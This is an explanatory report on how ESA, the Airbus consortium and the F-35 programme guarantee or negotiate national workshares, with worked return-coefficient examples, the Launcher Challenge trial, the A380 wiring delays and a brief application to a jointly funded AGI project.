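# Guaranteed national workshares in ESA, Airbus and the F-35 programme, and their use in a joint AGI project

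## What does it mean to guarantee a country a share of the work?

Governments that jointly fund an aircraft, rocket or satellite usually want firms in their own countries to do some of the work. Joint programmes in aerospace and defence have long had to decide how far to guarantee this, and the European Space Agency (ESA), the aircraft maker Airbus and the American-led F-35 fighter programme have each dealt with it differently.

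When Britain joined the F-35 programme, the United States wanted it to pay about a tenth of the development cost, or roughly $2.5 billion, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by the US Congress's audit office that uses the aircraft's earlier name. Britain did not have the funds for that, and the two governments settled on $2.056 billion. A government that spends that much abroad will want to know what its own firms will build, but the agreement did not reserve any share of the work for Britain. British firms did have a large place in the programme, with BAE Systems as a teammate of the American company Lockheed Martin and Rolls-Royce as a major subcontractor on the engine, but they owed those positions to dealings with American companies. Under ESA's rules, paying a tenth of the cost would have entitled British firms to close to a tenth of the contracts.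 Among the Airbus partners, it would have led to a negotiation, probably about which piece of the airframe Britain should make.

Even the "tenth" depends on which total is used. The sum that Britain agreed to pay is about 8 per cent of the $25 billion total that the American target implies. By 2003 the expected cost of development had risen to $33.1 billion, and the same sum was only 6.2 per cent of that. The partners did not have to share the increase. So anyone who promises work "in proportion" to payment has to settle which total counts, and at what date.

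### The basic terms

*Juste retour*, French for "fair return", is the general principle that a member's industry should receive work in proportion to what its government pays. A country that covers 10 per cent of the cost expects its firms to win about 10 per cent of the contracts. *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry's trade association, Eurospace, describes the ESA version as a return of each state's investment in the form of contracts, minus the agency's management costs. A country's firms can therefore win exactly their fair share of the contracts and still receive less money than their government paid.

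*Workshare* is the part of a joint programme's work, by value, that firms do in one country. British Aerospace's work on the wing of the Airbus A320 made up 17 per cent of the total, as Moxon reported in the trade magazine *Flight International*. Workshare describes where the work happens, whereas juste retour is a rule about where it ought to happen, so a country can have a workshare without any such rule. The Dutch firm Fokker Aerostructures, for instance, had a contract to develop composite doors for the F-35 although nobody had promised the Netherlands a quota.

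*Best value* means awarding work to the bidder with the best mix of price, quality and delivery, without a national quota. In the F-35 programme, some partner governments raised concerns about competitions that their firms had lost, and were told that the firms' bids were far above the competitive range.

A *prime contractor* is the company that holds the main contract and chooses or manages the subcontractors. Lockheed Martin has been the prime contractor for the F-35 airframe since October 2001. When the prime contractor picks the suppliers, a defence ministry that wants work for its country's industry has to lobby a company as well as a foreign government.

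An *in-kind contribution* is a member's payment in components, services or facilities instead of money. Denmark owed $125 million for F-35 development and covered $15 million of it by lending an F-16 with support equipment for flight tests and arranging for a study to use NATO command and control assets. Turkey paid its whole share in cash.

A *side payment* is anything of value given to a state to make joining or staying in a joint project worthwhile. The F-35 development agreements offered partners the prospect of income from levies on aircraft sold to countries outside the partnership, which is a monetary side payment. A contract for a domestic factory is also a side payment if the government would not have joined without it.

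### Workshare and offsets

Workshares and offsets both turn a government's spending on equipment into business for firms at home, and people often use the terms interchangeably. *Offsets in Defense Trade*, a page from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which monitors the practice, describes offsets as industrial compensation that foreign governments require as a condition of buying defence goods or services from abroad, so an offset is something a seller owes a customer. A workshare, by contrast, is a share of a programme's own work, and it belongs to a state that is paying for the programme alongside others.

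An offset need not relate to the weapon sold. US regulations, in eCFR's *Reporting of Offsets Agreements in Sales of Weapon Systems or Defense-Related Items* (1994), distinguish direct offsets, which relate to the article sold, from indirect ones, which do not. If an American company sells a fighter and has a firm in the buying country make one of the fighter's components, the offset is direct. If the company instead buys goods from that firm that it doesn't use in the fighter, or arranges a line of credit so that the firm can make an unrelated product, the offset is indirect. A workshare has no indirect form, because a country whose firms received orders for office furniture instead of satellite parts would be compensated without doing any of the work on the satellite.

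Offsets and workshares also differ in their remedies. In an offset agreement the obligation falls on the selling firm, which may face penalties for non-performance, such as liquidated damages (a sum fixed in advance) or exclusion from future contracts, although some agreements require only its best efforts. When a joint programme falls short on a workshare, the member must complain to the other members or to the body that manages the programme, and any correction takes work away from another member's industry.

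In offsets and some workshare schemes, the recorded value can differ from the money paid. Under US reporting rules, firms must report both the actual dollar value of an offset transaction and the credit they claim for it, which may include multipliers. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest before it calculates each country's share. An accurate percentage in either system can therefore mislead a reader who takes it for a share of the money paid.

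Canada gave up offsets as a partner in the F-35 programme but later sought them as a customer. It has been a partner since 1997, and Public Works and Government Services Canada's *Joint Strike Fighter Program* explains that all the partners agreed to forgo offsets. The partnership agreement, as quoted by Industry Canada, bars participants from requiring "work sharing or other industrial or commercial compensation" except as the agreement itself provides. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, on openparliament.ca, places this clause in section 7.6. Yet Canada's ordinary procurement policy at the time required winners of defence contracts to place business in Canada equal to the value of the contract. When Canada later prepared to invite bids for 88 new fighters, it included a requirement on industrial offsets. The War Zone's *Canada’s CF-18 Replacement Competition Structure Seems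 To Have Already Disqualified The F-35* reported that this requirement could exclude the F-35 from the start.

### From a formula to a right to bid

Arrangements for sharing work range from strict to loose, and ESA's is near the strict end. ESA says industrial activity in each member state must be in proportion to that state's funding of each project, and a surplus in one programme may not make up for a shortfall in another. The agency tracks this with a return coefficient, which is a country's share of the weighted value of contracts divided by its share of contributions. A coefficient of 1 means the two shares match exactly. Britain's was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2024, according to the UK Space Agency.

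JAXA's *Annex V*, the Japanese space agency's online copy of the ESA Convention's rules on industry, gives 1 as the ideal coefficient but guarantees only a minimum. That minimum was 0.8 for the first three-year period. The ESA Council, in which the member states sit, may revise it for later periods but may never set it below 0.8. A member therefore has a claim to something near its proportional share, and there is a procedure for when it gets less.

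Countries can share work in proportion to what they pay without balancing the two in every programme. OCCAR, a European organisation that manages joint arms programmes, takes this approach. Its member states gave up calculating juste retour programme by programme, on the ground that rigid workshares had reduced the benefits of competition and cooperation. OCCAR's *Policies & Methods* instead describes a "global balance" of work against cost over several programmes and several years. A country may get less than its share of the work on a helicopter and more on a missile without anyone breaking a promise. For a finance minister, the weakness is that the missile may be years away, and OCCAR's board only considers what action, if any, to take on an imbalance.

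The Airbus partners divided the aircraft itself. Each national company specialised in certain sections and delivered them complete to the final assembly line, with the wing coming from Britain and the horizontal tailplane from Spain. Each company also held a stake in the consortium, and the partners tried to keep work and stake roughly in line. British Aerospace was a full partner with a 20 per cent stake but had only 17 per cent of the work on the A320, so it received extra work on the wing to make up the difference. This was probably juste retour in spirit, but the partners had no general formula like ESA's. They bargained over each aircraft and could agree on a different division for the next.

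The F-35 programme guarantees its partners relatively little. Partner governments pay different amounts for different levels of access and influence, but the payment entitles their firms only to compete for work. The memorandum between the governments commits the US Department of Defense to make its contractors choose suppliers by competition "to the maximum practical extent". However, GAO found that Lockheed Martin had signed agreements with some partner governments and suppliers about which contracts they could bid for, and that in at least one case it had promised a foreign contractor predetermined work. Lockheed Martin made these commitments itself, and the US government did not guarantee that any partner would recover its investment.

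| | ESA | Airbus consortium | F-35 (development phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Member states: a percentage tied to GDP for mandatory activities, and a sum of their own choosing for optional programmes | National partner companies, each with a stake in the consortium | The United States (about 86 per cent) and eight partner governments (about 14 per cent) |
| **Who allocates the work** | ESA, through tenders in which bidders must balance the nationalities in their teams | The partners, by negotiation over each aircraft | The prime contractors, mainly by competition |
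| **The promise** | Contracts close to proportional to contributions, with a minimum level | Particular sections of the aircraft, roughly in line with each partner's stake | A chance to bid, and no quota |
| **If the promise fails** | ESA's Director General proposes a remedy to take effect within a year; if the gap persists, closing it takes precedence over the normal contracting rules | The partners bargain again and may shift work between them | No quota exists to enforce; a partner can complain to the US Department of Defense, and most could withdraw from the phase if industrial participation was unsatisfactory |

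The arrangements differ more in the last row than in the third. An ESA member with too little work can trigger a procedure that ends by overriding the agency's rules for placing contracts. An F-35 partner with too little work could get a hearing and, in most cases, withdraw from the programme. The threat to withdraw matters to a programme that wants the partner's money and aircraft orders, but a government can carry it out only once, and it loses its place in the programme when it does.

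### Why governments ask for work

Jobs are the most visible reason for a country to want a share of the work. When a ministry buys abroad, the wages go to foreign workers, and it would rather have some of that employment at home, especially in regions with few employers other than a shipyard or an aircraft plant. Skills are a separate but related reason, because a contract can employ many people on routine tasks and teach them little. Moxon credits the Airbus division of labour with keeping the skill base in each partner country, because every national company went on making large and demanding pieces of an airliner. It also makes sense for ESA to weight contracts by technological interest, since two contracts of equal price may be worth quite different amounts to the country that receives them.

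Governments also care about security of supply, the ability to get, repair and keep using equipment without depending on anyone else's goodwill. Several F-35 partners wanted technical data so that they could plan for a "sovereign support infrastructure" to maintain the aircraft themselves. A small repair centre may be far more useful for that purpose than a large contract to make brackets.

A guaranteed share can also help a government get the spending through its own parliament. Some F-35 partners told GAO that political support at home would depend largely on winning contracts whose total value approached or exceeded what they had paid towards development. They also had expectations about when the contracts would arrive and which of their companies would win them. Eurospace, which represents the companies that receive ESA's contracts, describes ESA's guarantee as a way to attract member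 states' investment in the first place. Eurospace has an interest in defending the system, but the purpose it describes is plausible, because a minister can defend a contribution more easily by pointing to a factory than to a share in a satellite.

Work that serves one of these motives may not serve the others. The contract that employs the most people may teach the fewest skills, and neither jobs nor skills make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Two governments with the same percentage of the work may therefore have received very different things.

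### The same question in a joint AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people, though proposals define it slightly differently. Under proposals for a joint AGI project, several governments would together fund and oversee the building of such a system. The organisers would want money, electricity, specialised chips and researchers from the members, and perhaps a commitment not to back a rival effort. A government with no leading AI company of its own would be in much the same position as Britain was with the F-35, asked for a large sum and unsure what work its own people would get in return. The organisers could offer it part of the research and engineering. They could also offer to put a compute site on its territory, meaning a data centre with the chips used to train or run AI models.

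Like an aircraft factory, a compute site has a fixed location, and a minister can open it. But a wing is of little use without the rest of the aircraft, while a hall full of chips can run many kinds of software. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) can run the model. Offering a partner a site may therefore give it some power over the product as well as a share of the work, depending on what the site stores and who controls it.

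## How does ESA return contracts to the countries that pay?

ESA's members fund mandatory activities and optional programmes. The mandatory activities include the science programme, basic technology research and the agency's own infrastructure. Every member state pays for these according to its gross domestic product, and they account for about 20 per cent of members' funding. The other 80 per cent goes to optional programmes, such as launchers, Earth observation and telecommunications, where each government decides whether to join and how much to contribute. ESA also runs projects for outside customers, including parts of the EU's Copernicus programme, and says its agreement with each customer sets how industry takes part.

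Governments use their freedom to choose how much they contribute to ESA's optional programmes. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each country pledged in November 2025, when ministers met in Bremen to fund the agency's next few years. Poland pledged €55 million to the first phase of a new Earth observation programme for security and crisis response, more than France, Germany and Italy combined. Spain alone funded a €325 million part of the same programme. Governments pledged €2.98 billion for exploration, less than the €3.77 billion ESA had proposed. Before pledging, a minister can ask which domestic firms would get contracts, and can pledge less if the answer is disappointing.

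### What the Convention requires

ESA's predecessors already followed a principle of fair return, and the founding states carried it into the ESA Convention, the treaty they signed in 1975. Article VII of the treaty, which ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* reproduces, sets four aims for the agency's industrial policy. ESA should meet the needs of the space programme cost-effectively, make European industry more competitive, let all members take part equitably in view of what they pay, and use free competitive bidding. Only the last aim has an exception, which applies where competition would be "incompatible with other defined objectives of industrial policy". ESA may therefore set competition aside when the best bid would not give members their fair share of the work, and Article VII sets no figure for how much extra it may pay to do so.

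Annex V measures "equitably" by the return coefficient, which is a country's share of the weighted contracts divided by its share of the contributions. Both sets of shares add up to 100 per cent, so the coefficients average 1 when each counts in proportion to what its country pays. ESA therefore can't raise one member's coefficient without lowering someone else's.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and keeps a cumulative total, which the Council formally reviews every three years. A country below the minimum gets the two-stage remedy only after this review. ESA first spends a year trying to correct the shortfall under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, correcting it takes priority over those rules. This remedy is strong, but a country that falls behind just after one review could wait almost three years for the next, and then another year before ESA can override the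 normal rules. The quarterly figures would give early warning of the shortfall.

JAXA's copy of the annex contains two further protections that don't depend on the overall coefficient. First, the Council receives separate assessments for different categories of contract, in particular advanced research and development. A country with plenty of routine work but hardly any research therefore has grounds for complaint even if its coefficient is 1. Second, ESA needs the agreement of a firm's government to exclude the firm from competing in a field for reasons of industrial policy.

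### A worked example

Suppose a country pays €100 million of the €1 billion that members contribute to a programme, and pays into nothing else. Its share of the contributions is 10 per cent. ESA keeps some of the money for its own costs and places contracts worth €900 million, of which the country's firms win €90 million. That is 10 per cent of the contracts by price, so the coefficient would be 1.

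Before ESA works out the shares, it multiplies the value of each contract by a factor for technological interest, which the Council sets. In this example, the factor is 1 for development work and 0.5 for routine work, such as putting up buildings. These factors and all the sums are illustrative. Of the country's €90 million, €60 million is for routine work.

| Illustrative figures | The country | All other members | Total |
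|---|---|---|---|
| **Contributions** | €100m | €900m | €1,000m |
| **Development contracts (weight 1)** | €30m | €670m | €700m |
| **Routine contracts (weight 0.5)** | €60m | €140m | €200m |
| **All contracts, by price** | €90m | €810m | €900m |
| **All contracts, weighted** | €60m | €740m | €800m |
| **Share of weighted contracts** | 7.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| **Share of contributions** | 10% | 90% | 100% |
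| **Return coefficient** | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1 |

Weighting has lowered the coefficient from 1 to 0.75, although the country's firms have lost no business. To get back to 1, the country needs weighted contracts worth €80 million instead of €60 million. ESA could move either €20 million of development work or €40 million of routine work there from firms elsewhere. If it placed new contracts in the country instead, it would need about €22 million of development work, because new contracts also add to the total.

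If the country were guaranteed only the Convention's original minimum of 0.8, moving €4 million of development work would be enough. A guaranteed minimum can thus be worth much less than a guarantee of proportional work, and a government should know which it is getting.

The other members' coefficient is only 1.03, because together they are much bigger than the country with the shortfall. A small member can therefore be a quarter short of its due while no other member seems to have much more than its due, but firms elsewhere still have to give up the €20 million. The weights are also open to argument. The member states choose them through the Council, and each state's return depends on the choice.

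### How the minimum changed

By the end of 1996 the Council had raised the floor from 0.8 to 0.96. Three countries were then below it, according to ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy*, which ministers passed in March 1997. Finland was improving. Sweden and Switzerland together were short of contracts worth 33 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), and the ministers ordered special measures of that size to bring both up to 0.96. Members with a surplus above 10 million ECU had to pay for the measures, each in proportion to its surplus. So the guarantee had some force, at least for these two countries.

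The same ministers wanted more open competition, with "fixed expectations" playing a smaller part. Instead of relying on one high floor, they set a different guarantee for each type of activity and let contributions move:

- For mandatory activities, each member would have a coefficient of at least 0.9 at every three-year review, and ESA would make up any deficit over the next three years.
- For the optional studies that prepare a new programme, ESA would ignore geographical return when it chose the teams. It would restore the balance for the technology work afterwards, by changing how much each country paid in the next period.
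- For optional development programmes, a country would get at least 80 per cent of the work that its initial pledge implied. Above that level its contribution would follow the work its firms had won, up to 120 per cent of the pledge.

Suppose a government pledges €100 million to a development programme and its firms win 90 per cent of the corresponding work. Under the 1997 principles it would pay €90 million. Its coefficient would then return to about 1, because ESA has reduced the payment to match the work. This is fair to the taxpayer, but a government that joined to build up its space industry would still end up with less industry than it planned for.

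The ministers also decided to close the cumulative statistics ESA had kept since 1972 and start a new count on 1 January 2000, so that old imbalances would not constrain the agency. Members with an unsatisfactory coefficient at the end of 1999 would first receive special measures, again at the expense of those with large surpluses.

Since then, according to ESA, the Council has set a required ratio for a given period, with 0.98 as an example. The trade news site European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the actual return at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all member states over five years. These figures can't be the range of return coefficients as ESA defines them, because those average 1 and Britain's was 0.99 in late 2024. They may be a minimum that every member reaches, or the money that comes back for each euro paid, which stays below one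 euro because ESA first deducts its management costs.

### Overall return and return by programme

ESA calculates an overall return coefficient for each country and a separate return for each programme, and it sets fixed minimums for each category of programme. This makes its two descriptions of the guarantee compatible. One says that ESA judges return "globally over determined periods", and the other says that extra work in one programme may not make up for a shortfall in another. The overall coefficient triggers the Convention's two-stage remedy. Suppose that a country pays equal amounts into Earth observation and telecommunications, and has a coefficient of 1.3 in Earth observation and 0.7 in telecommunications. Its overall coefficient is 1, but it can still object to its treatment in telecommunications.

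Separate tests make sense because different countries pay for different programmes. If only Germany and Spain fund a programme, any surplus for German firms means a shortfall for Spanish firms. If ESA compensated Spain with work from another programme that Sweden funds, Swedish firms could lose contracts because of an imbalance in a programme Sweden didn't fund.

ESA has varied the weight it puts on each test. For 1997 to 1999, the ministers gave priority to the overall return because they were trying to clear up old imbalances. The Convention also allows the original participants in an optional programme to leave that programme out of the overall coefficient if they all agree. ESA is closer to OCCAR's "global balance" than the ban on compensating between programmes suggests, because both organisations keep a running total, although ESA also sets limits for individual programmes.

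### What the rule does to a bid

A company that wants to lead an ESA project has to choose its partners partly by nationality. ESA's invitations to tender often restrict which countries' firms may take part. Within that limit, the bidder has to assemble a team whose work roughly matches the contributions of the participating states. If Italy pays 30 per cent of the cost of a satellite and Portugal 2 per cent, the bidder needs Italian partners for nearly a third of the work and a Portuguese firm for a small part of it. A German supplier with a better product may be left out because German firms on the team already have Germany's share. Some tenders also limit the role of the large systems integrators and favour small or independent companies.

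These constraints still apply after ESA has chosen a winner. Under the 1997 principles, industry bears the consequences if the distribution of work among countries shifts during development, unless ESA caused the shift. A prime contractor may create a political problem by replacing a failing subcontractor with a firm in another country, even if the change solves a technical problem.

ESA must also decide which country a company belongs to, which isn't obvious for a multinational with subsidiaries in several of them. The Convention gives four criteria: where the company has its registered office, makes its decisions, does its research and will carry out the work. The Council settles doubtful cases. ESA audits companies to check their nationality, paying particular attention to subsidiaries and to countries with too little work. A large French or German group could open an office in a country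 that is owed contracts, win one there and do the engineering at home, so ESA gives most weight to where a company adds value.

Before the euro, ESA had a simpler way to check where work took place. It relied mainly on the currency of payment, which bidders had to match to the country doing the work. Payment in euros doesn't identify the country, and ESA says its requirements have become "even more stringent" since the change. Guaranteeing national work therefore requires inspectors to check where it is done, as well as a formula.

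### The call to abolish the rule

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended that ESA give up geographical return in a report on competitiveness commissioned by the EU. European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* describes the part on space. The European space industry's sales fell from €8.6 billion in 2021 to €8.3 billion in 2022, and launchers were one of the main sources of the decline. Draghi argued that Europe's launcher programmes had "failed to react" to changes in technology. He blamed complex decision-making, a governance structure based on geographical return, and the lack of a preference for European suppliers.

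Draghi names three causes together, so his argument doesn't show how much of the damage geographical return did. The rule was also in force before sales began to fall in 2017, so it can't explain the decline by itself, but it could well explain a slow response. A rocket maker that has to keep suppliers in many countries will find it hard to adopt a new design that needs only half of them. Measurement is needed to establish whether this has made European launchers more expensive, and by how much.

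ESA's members had taken the opposite view less than two years earlier. ESA (2022), a resolution from their ministerial meeting that November, listed geographical return among the "distinctive elements of the ESA model" that had proved useful over time. After a Council meeting in December 2024, ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, responded to the calls for abolition. He called geographical return "a very fundamental rule" and said there was "no question" about whether it should apply, European Spaceflight reported. He was passing on what the governments that fund ESA had said. His remarks are good evidence that those governments are attached to the rule, but they do not answer Draghi's complaint that it makes ESA slow. Draghi's report did not bind ESA's members, because ESA is not an EU body and its members include Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

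The governments did accept that the rule needed simplifying. A "Tiger Team" from industry, the member states and ESA's management recommended to the same Council meeting that ESA keep the principle but track fewer separate "return lines" and use broader programmes with more flexible budgets. If ESA has to balance the work within each of twenty small budgets, almost every contract has to go to a particular country. With one large budget, ESA can choose the best bidder more often and balance the work through other contracts.

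### Competition first, contributions afterwards

A more radical proposal, "fair contribution", reverses the usual order, in which a government pledges money and ESA then looks for work to match. ESA instead holds the competition first and chooses the best proposals, and governments then contribute according to how well their firms have done, as Payload's *ESA Launches its Launcher Challenge* explains. If a country's firms win 14 per cent of the work, its government pays 14 per cent of the cost, so the coefficient is 1 without anyone steering contracts to particular countries.

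ESA's space transportation director, Tolker-Nielsen, described the idea in October 2024 in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. Companies could form consortia "according to programme needs", and ESA would keep returns balanced by aligning countries' contributions with the results. This resembles the 1997 rule for development programmes, but without its limits of 80 and 120 per cent.

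However, those limits protected governments. Without them, a treasury may have to pay much more than it planned because a domestic firm did well or a foreign prime contractor chose a domestic supplier. The trade journalist de Selding, in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, calls the policy "fair return" and reports that prime contractors could pick their teams without regard to nationality, though the list of subcontractors might change later if necessary. He adds that some industry officials doubted governments would accept "a de facto subsidization", presumably of other countries' firms.

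ESA chose the European Launcher Challenge, a competition to support new private rocket companies, for the first trial. The companies had to build their rockets in ESA or EU member states and launch them from European territory, but ESA did not tell them how to divide the work among countries. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge preselected challengers unveiled* (2025) named five companies in July 2025. Governments pledged their money at the ministerial council in November, a total of €902 million according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ESA выделило €543,6 млн 3 европейским ракетным компаниям* (2026). One of the five, Orbex, which operated in Britain and Denmark, had to withdraw in February 2026 when it went into administration. On 27 August 2026 ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) announced contracts with three others, worth €543.6 million in all, and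 said that a contract with the fifth, the French firm MaiaSpace, was nearly ready.

| Company | Reserved by governments | Contract | Main funder | Other funders | Launch site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Isar Aerospace (Germany)** | €205.65m | €197.8m | Germany | Austria, Norway | Norway |
| **Rocket Factory Augsburg (Germany)** | €190.51m | €186.9m | Germany | Britain | Britain |
| **PLD Space (Spain)** | €169.1m | €158.9m | Spain | Germany | French Guiana |

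Each company's main funder is its own government, and Norway and Britain are each helping to pay for the rocket that will launch from their territory. There is no common pot, and each contract draws on the countries that chose to join it, according to *543 miljoner euro till tre raketbolag* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Sweden is not one of ESA's listed funders, and none of the three rockets will launch from its site at Esrange. Governments that had little to gain seem to have stayed away, as one would expect if they still think in terms of fair return.

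The amounts also suggest that national budgets influenced the funding, as well as the competition. When ESA opened the call for proposals, Payload reported that each company could receive at most €169 million. Governments later reserved well over that for each of the two German firms, most likely because Germany was willing to pay for German rockets.

The trial has shown that governments will pay for their own firms after a competition. It has hardly tested whether they will pay for a winner from another country, which is what de Selding's sceptics were worried about. Austria's contribution to Isar Aerospace comes closest, since Austria had no winning company or launch site of its own, but Germany is paying for most of that contract. With five companies selected and a separate contract for each, most of the countries that cared about rockets had a company to support. A programme to build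 a single large satellite under one prime contractor would be much harder to fund this way, because several governments would have to pay for a team chosen and led by another country's company.

There is also no evidence yet that the method produces better rockets. None of the three companies had reached orbit when it signed its contract. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* requires each to reach orbit by the end of 2027, and ESA releases the money as they pass milestones.

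At the end of 2025, ESA had yet to carry out a general reform of geographical return in its other programmes. European Spaceflight had expected member states to vote on a revised policy at the November ministerial council. Member states pledged a record €22.3 billion there, 31 per cent more than in 2022, but the announcement of the results, ESA (2025), does not mention geographical return. Twelve days after the meeting, Aschbacher wrote in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (2025) that ESA "will also update its procurement rules and geo-return frameworks". He was still urging change in September 2026, when he told a forum of space companies that Europe's future in space needed "de-bureaucratisation and de-fragmentation", according to ESA (2026). Ministers are due to meet again in Rome on 15 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *ESA outlines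 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions* (2026), and will take the next large set of funding decisions in 2028.

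## How did the Airbus partners divide the aircraft between them?

Airbus started as a partnership of national aircraft makers, which built most of each airframe in their own factories, while companies such as General Electric and Rolls-Royce supplied the engines. Until 2001 the partners jointly owned Airbus Industrie, a small organisation in Toulouse that sold and supported the aircraft. In 1999 Aerospatiale of France and Dasa of Germany each held 37.9 per cent, British Aerospace held 20 per cent and CASA of Spain held 4.2 per cent. Airbus Industrie bought the sections of each aircraft from its owners and collected payment from the airlines. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French type of business partnership that wine cooperatives typically used, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Contender*.

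The two engineers who set up this system, Roger Béteille and Felix Kracht, wanted to avoid the mistakes of Concorde, which Britain and France had assembled on separate lines. They insisted on a single assembly line in Toulouse. Factories in the other countries would send it large sections with the wiring, pipes and insulation already installed, so that few workers would have to move to France. Moxon reported that final assembly took only 4 per cent of the working hours.

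The governments lent the companies much of the development money, to be repaid from aircraft sales, and agreed how to divide the work according to that funding. *Arrangements between the Governments of the French Republic, the Federal Republic of Germany* and three other countries, signed in Madrid in July 1995, set the terms for the A330 and A340. Britain could lend up to £450 million and France up to 7.8 billion francs. Factories were to share production "as far as possible" in the same proportions as development, and if they couldn't, a committee of the governments would "consider the matter". This rule of proportion was much weaker than ESA's.

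The agreement was also flexible about where the work took place. If a country's industry did not carry out development work allocated to it, the work still counted as that country's unless the committee decided otherwise. ESA, by contrast, sends auditors to catch companies that have their allocated work done elsewhere. The governments were stricter about money, and Airbus Industrie and the companies had to pay any development costs above the agreed amounts.

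### Owners who were also suppliers

Each partner sold sections to Airbus Industrie and also took a share of its profit or loss. Suppose British Aerospace raised the price of its wings by €10 million. It would receive the €10 million as a supplier, while Airbus Industrie's profit would fall by the same amount. As a 20 per cent owner, British Aerospace would bear only €2 million of that fall, gaining €8 million at the other partners' expense. Every partner had the same incentive to raise its prices, so they had to argue about what each section was worth.

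The partners' stakes and workshares also gave them different interests in the general level of prices. British Aerospace owned 20 per cent of Airbus Industrie but at first had 17 per cent of the work on the A320. If all the partners had raised their prices in step, adding €100 million to Airbus Industrie's costs, British Aerospace would have gained €17 million as a supplier and lost €20 million as an owner. A partner whose workshare exceeded its stake would have gained from the same rise. Extra work on the wing brought British Aerospace's workshare closer to its stake and so reduced its loss from a general price rise, but it would still have profited from raising the price of its wings alone.

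Mike Turner, who ran the British side of Airbus for seven years, described how the partners manoeuvred over work and pay in an interview with Jasper, *Mike Turner of 20% stockholder BAE Systems explains why the AIC move was vital*. Each partner's position depended on whether its share of the work was above or below its stake. On the A320, the partners took years after the launch to settle what each would be paid. Turner admitted that he and the other members of the supervisory board put their own companies above Airbus.

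Outsiders could not easily see what any of this cost. French law did not require Airbus Industrie to publish accounts, and the partners merged the profits and losses on their sections into their own accounts. When the French and German partners first disclosed their Airbus profits, for 1999, Dasa had made €300 million and Aerospatiale €189 million on roughly equal amounts of work. Jasper took this as a sign that the German factories were more efficient. Dasa's chairman pointed out that the French had always carried more of the development costs, and many people in the industry thought that final assembly, most of which was in France, lost money. The published figures were not enough to tell which explanation was right. The partners did not even report the same loss for Airbus Industrie itself that year. Dasa reported $194 million, and the British partner, which included other costs, reported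 $330 million.

### Bargaining over one aircraft at a time

The partners fought hardest over final assembly, although it took only 4 per cent of the hours and may have been unprofitable. Around 1990 the French and German partners quarrelled over the A321, a longer version of the A320, and Hamburg got an assembly line for it. Hamburg later got the A319 too. In the late 1990s they had the same dispute over the smaller A318, and Germany won again. In exchange, Toulouse kept the assembly of the larger A330 and A340 and took on their interior furnishing. Both sides probably wanted more than the wages, since a country that assembles airliners can more easily call itself an airliner manufacturer than one that makes tailplanes.

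The partners also moved fuselage work between France and Germany, whose portions varied a good deal from the first Airbus, the A300, to the later A330, A340 and A380. This helped to keep each partner's work in line with its stake, but some of the results were odd. British factories sent out A320 wings fully equipped, while A330 and A340 wings went to Bremen to be equipped. Turner thought that only one method could be the best.

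The partners' largest bargain was over the A380, a double-decker airliner with room for 555 passengers. Hamburg would build the forward and rear fuselage, and Toulouse would assemble the aircraft. Each A380 would then fly to Hamburg to have its cabin fitted before delivery. Airbus had recently decided to assemble and furnish each of its other aircraft in one place. It justified the exception by the importance of the A380's interior, but Moxon thought the decision clearly also came from "extremely tough negotiations" over the division of work.

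### One company in 2001

The A380 was too big a project for the old arrangement. It needed about $10 billion of investment, and Turner asked how the partners could agree on what a wing was worth compared with a cockpit. The partners and the governments that would lend some of the money insisted that Airbus become a single company first. Negotiations became easier in 2000, when the French, German and Spanish partners merged into the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), because only two owners then had to agree instead of four. EADS took 80 per cent of the new Airbus company, and British Aerospace, by then called BAE Systems, took 20 per cent. Airbus itself took ownership of the factories in July 2001.

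After that, neither owner could gain by charging Airbus more for a wing, because both earned their money from the whole company's profits. Airbus expected the merger to save €350 million a year by 2004, only about 2 per cent of its sales, so by its own estimate the consortium had been awkward to run but not extremely expensive. Turner said there was little obvious duplication to remove because each country had specialised, whereas the Eurofighter programme had several assembly sites.

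The governments' interests hardly changed after the shares changed hands, and ministers still wanted jobs in Hamburg or Toulouse. Airbus also kept national subsidiaries with their own managers and engineers, and the division of A380 work that the partners had already agreed.

### How the wires came up short

An electrical harness is a bundle of wires, cut to length and fitted with connectors before it goes into the aircraft. The A380 needed about 530 kilometres of cable and 100,000 wires, as Christian Streiff, Airbus's new chief executive, told his staff in a speech printed by FlightGlobal (2006). Engineers planned the wires' routes using a digital mock-up, a shared computer model of the whole aircraft.

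Noël Forgeard, an earlier chief executive, had asked engineers in every country to use the same design program, version 5 of Catia. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), the German engineers stayed with version 4 and entered their work into the shared model in ways that distorted it. The errors appeared when workers installed the harnesses in real fuselages. Some wires were too thick to bend as they did in the model. Others did not reach the next section, and Airbus's programme chief Tom Williams explained in AIN's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) that a cable laid from the front of the aircraft to the back could end up half a metre short.

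Airbus had identified the bottleneck by spring 2005, but it kept the sections moving. Andreas Fehring, the A380's programme manager, told Kingsley-Jones that when a subassembly reached its deadline unfinished, the factory sent it to Toulouse anyway. In June 2005 Airbus's German arm denied a press report of late deliveries, according to DW's *Airbus' German Wing Denies Parts Delay* (2005). The denial may well have been true, since a section could arrive on time but incomplete. Toulouse then had to rewire aircraft that were already structurally assembled. Changes had to be made to the test aircraft too, so a change that took 100 hours on one aircraft took 1,300 across the thirteen already built. More than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg eventually came to Toulouse to help.

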